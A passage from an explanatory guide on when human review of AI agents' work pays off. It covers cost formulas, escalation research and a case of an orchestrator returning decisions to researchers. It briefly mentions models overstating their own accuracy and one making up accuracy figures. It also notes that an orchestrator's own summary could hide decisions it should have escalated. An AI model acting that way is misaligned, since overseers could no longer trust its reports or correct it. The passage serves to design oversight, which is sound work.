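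Here e is the chance of an error, s is the share of errors the reviewer catches, L is the loss an error would cause, c is the cost of a review, and b is the expected cost of wrongly blocking good work.

Suppose 2% of reports contain a serious error, and the account manager catches 60% of those. Each review takes $20 of their time. They also hold back about one good report in 20, at a cost of $100 each time, which brings the average cost of a review to about $25. If an error would cost $10,000, review is worthwhile because it saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × $10,000 = $120. It saves only $6 if an error would cost $500. Review breaks even when an error would cost about $2,080.

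*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives almost the same rule for software that reads financial documents. It leaves out wrongly blocked work and starts from the errors that remain after review. A field on a document deserves review if:

$$q < 1 - r - \frac{c}{L}$$

Here q is the chance that the field is correct, and r is the chance that it is still wrong after review. In the example, q is 0.98 and r is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008. The right-hand side is 0.99 for a $10,000 loss, so review is worth its cost, but 0.952 for a $500 loss, so it isn't. The decision to review therefore depends on the size of the loss as well as the level of confidence, and a firm that reviews everything below 95% confidence would not check the field in either case.

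The share of errors caught is often the least certain number. If an error loses $10,000, the account manager has to catch at least 12.5% of errors for review to pay for itself. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, which would make review barely worthwhile. Late in a session they caught about 5%, and at that rate each $25 review would save only $10. Someone who reads one letter to clients they know well may catch a much larger share, but the firm should test this with planted errors before relying on it.

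The share also depends on how hard it is to check the work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that even careful people will sensibly skim when checking takes a lot of effort and harm from a missed error seems remote. It reports that people engaged more when checking was easier or the consequences of an error were more obvious. Printing the date of every price beside the fund's return might help the account manager more than a reminder to be careful.

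When people can't review everything that deserves it, they should start where review saves most. Suppose the account manager catches 60% of errors in each of three parts of the report, and each review costs $25 in all:

- The cover letter has a 2% chance of an error that costs $10,000, so review saves $95 after costs.
- The calculation of the return has a 5% chance of an error that costs $2,000, so review saves $35.
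- The market commentary has a 10% chance of an error that costs $500, so review saves $5.

If the account manager has time to read only one, it should be the cover letter, even though the commentary is five times as likely to be wrong. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that choosing cases in this order minimises total cost for any fixed number of reviews. Each additional review then saves no more than the one before it. Reid and colleagues propose a maximum load for each reviewer so that a queue doesn't force reviewers to rush. Above that load, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

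### What the rule leaves out

The rule uses averages, which are a poor guide to disasters. A 0.01% chance of losing $10 million and a 10% chance of losing $10,000 both have an expected cost of $1,000, but only the first could bankrupt a small firm. Some harm, such as losing the trustees' confidence, has no clear price. For actions that could cause these kinds of harm, a firm may want a checkpoint even when the calculation doesn't justify one, or it can prevent agents from taking them.

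The firm may also not know the error rate. In the example with a $10,000 loss, review would save $12 if the rate were 0.2% and $300 if it were 5%, so a wrong guess can change whether review is worth its cost. A new orchestrator has no record, which is a good reason to review everything at first. A clean record takes longer to build than people may expect. Even if reviewers caught every error, an orchestrator that made mistakes in 3% of reports would still have about a 5% chance of producing 100 in a row without one (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The old record may no longer apply after an upgrade to a new model.

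Errors can also spread from one step to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this in a simple model of the cost per action:

$$T(a) = c_r(1-a) + ha(1+\beta a)$$

In this formula, a is the share of actions that agents take without review, c_r is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how much that harm grows as more other actions go unreviewed. If errors don't spread (β = 0), a firm should review everything when h is greater than c_r and nothing when h is smaller.

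When errors spread between agents, review can be worthwhile even if it costs more than the harm from a single action. In one worked example, the harm per action is 0.8 times the cost of review, so the firm would review nothing if errors didn't spread. Because they do, the cheapest policy is to review about 92% of actions. That share falls to about a fifth when the harm is about a third of the cost of review. The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that review catches every error, but the example shows why assessing each step's cost separately can lead to too few checkpoints in a long chain of agents.

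The checkpoint rule also compares a human reviewer only with no reviewer, and another kind of check may be cheaper. Suppose a program catches 80% of the errors in the reports before anyone reads them. The error rate drops from 2% to 0.4%, and the account manager's review then saves $24, slightly less than it costs. This assumes that the account manager is as good at finding the remaining errors as the ones the program caught. Their review is worth more if they notice problems that no program checks for, such as a cheerful tone, and less if they tend to catch the same mistakes as the program.

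Finally, the rule ignores any claim to a human decision, such as that of an employee facing dismissal.

### Should the orchestrator decide when to ask?

Checkpoints set in advance can't cover every surprise. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) therefore combines checkpoints for specified actions with requests from individual agents and reviews that the orchestrator starts, for example when costs are building up or the group is behaving strangely. It warns that too many requests, or too little time to answer them, can make people's reviews worse.

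DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested whether language models ask at the right times. If the person always decides correctly, an agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below:

$$1 - \frac{\text{cost of asking}}{\text{cost of a mistake}}$$

If asking a person costs $20 and a mistake costs $10,000, the orchestrator should ask whenever its confidence is below 99.8%, so it should ask if it has 98% confidence in the benchmark. If the mistake would cost $500, the threshold falls to 96%, and the orchestrator should go ahead without asking.

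The researchers gave eight models decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan, and told them how accurate a simple prediction would be. The level of stated accuracy at which models escalated decisions varied widely. GPT-5-mini escalated about half of its decisions when the stated accuracy was 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano, from the same company, did so at 91%. Without that information, models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case.

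Telling a model how bad a mistake was compared with escalating helped it choose between acting and escalating, especially if it also reasoned at greater length. When a mistake was four times as bad, GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87%. After training on worked examples, a small version of Qwen got nearly every choice right, even on a kind of decision it hadn't seen in training. But when it wasn't told how accurate the prediction was, it got only about 84% right because it made up the accuracy figures.

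Most of these models are small, and each decision had only two options, so current orchestrators may do better or worse. The differences between models from the same company are still a reason to test an orchestrator before letting it choose what the account manager sees. Until then, the email to the trustees should have a fixed checkpoint that doesn't depend on the orchestrator's confidence.

### What an orchestrator handed back

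*AI Agents as a Research Team* (Gebran and Bentley, 2026) describes a project in which an AI orchestrator regularly returned decisions to people. The two researchers study stellar spectroscopy, the analysis of starlight by wavelength, and wanted a neural network that predicts a star's spectrum from its temperature, other physical properties and the amounts of five elements it contains. The orchestrator ran on xAI's Grok and managed eight specialist agents, including a programmer, a critic and an editor.

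The researchers supplied the question, a database of 216,651 simulated spectra and earlier code, and chose the network's nine inputs. The orchestrator proposed each stage of the work, and the researchers approved or changed it. The orchestrator then assigned the tasks, collected the results and referred some decisions to them.

| Matter | What the agents did | What the researchers decided |
|---|---|---|
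| Training the network | Proposed it and carried it out | Whether to start, separately from permission to test |
| A suspiciously large error | Found that the test used the wrong scaling files and reran it | To report the corrected result |
| An odd response to magnesium | Noticed it and questioned whether it was realistic | To publish the graph with a warning |
| Four alternative designs | Tested them against the original | To keep the original and describe the comparison as exploratory |
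| The paper | Drafted text and prepared figures | What to include, and to focus on the AI team |

The magnesium decision shows how the agents and researchers divided the work. More magnesium should normally deepen certain dark lines in a spectrum, but at the highest amount the network predicted shallower ones. The agents noticed this in their own results, and the critic objected to presenting the graph as evidence that the network was realistic. Nobody had run the simulations needed to check the prediction. The researchers decided what they were willing to claim under their names, and chose to publish the graph with a statement that the prediction had not been checked.

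In this account, people decided on the scope, the interpretation and what to publish, while the agents found the technical problems and the orchestrator assigned the work. This is close to the division suggested for the quarterly report. Human approval didn't guarantee quality, though. Gebran and Bentley acknowledge that the final test is less independent because the comparison of designs used 256 spectra from the set reserved for it.

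They estimate that the analysis and first draft took less than a week, starting from their existing database and code. They didn't record how much of their own time this took or compare the team with a single agent or a human group, so the project doesn't show that the arrangement saved work.

The account also comes from a summary that the orchestrator wrote afterwards, without the original conversation logs. The summary can describe the decisions the orchestrator returned, but it can't reveal any that the orchestrator made itself and should have returned. To find those, a firm would need a log that the orchestrator doesn't write, and someone to review a sample of the decisions the orchestrator kept.
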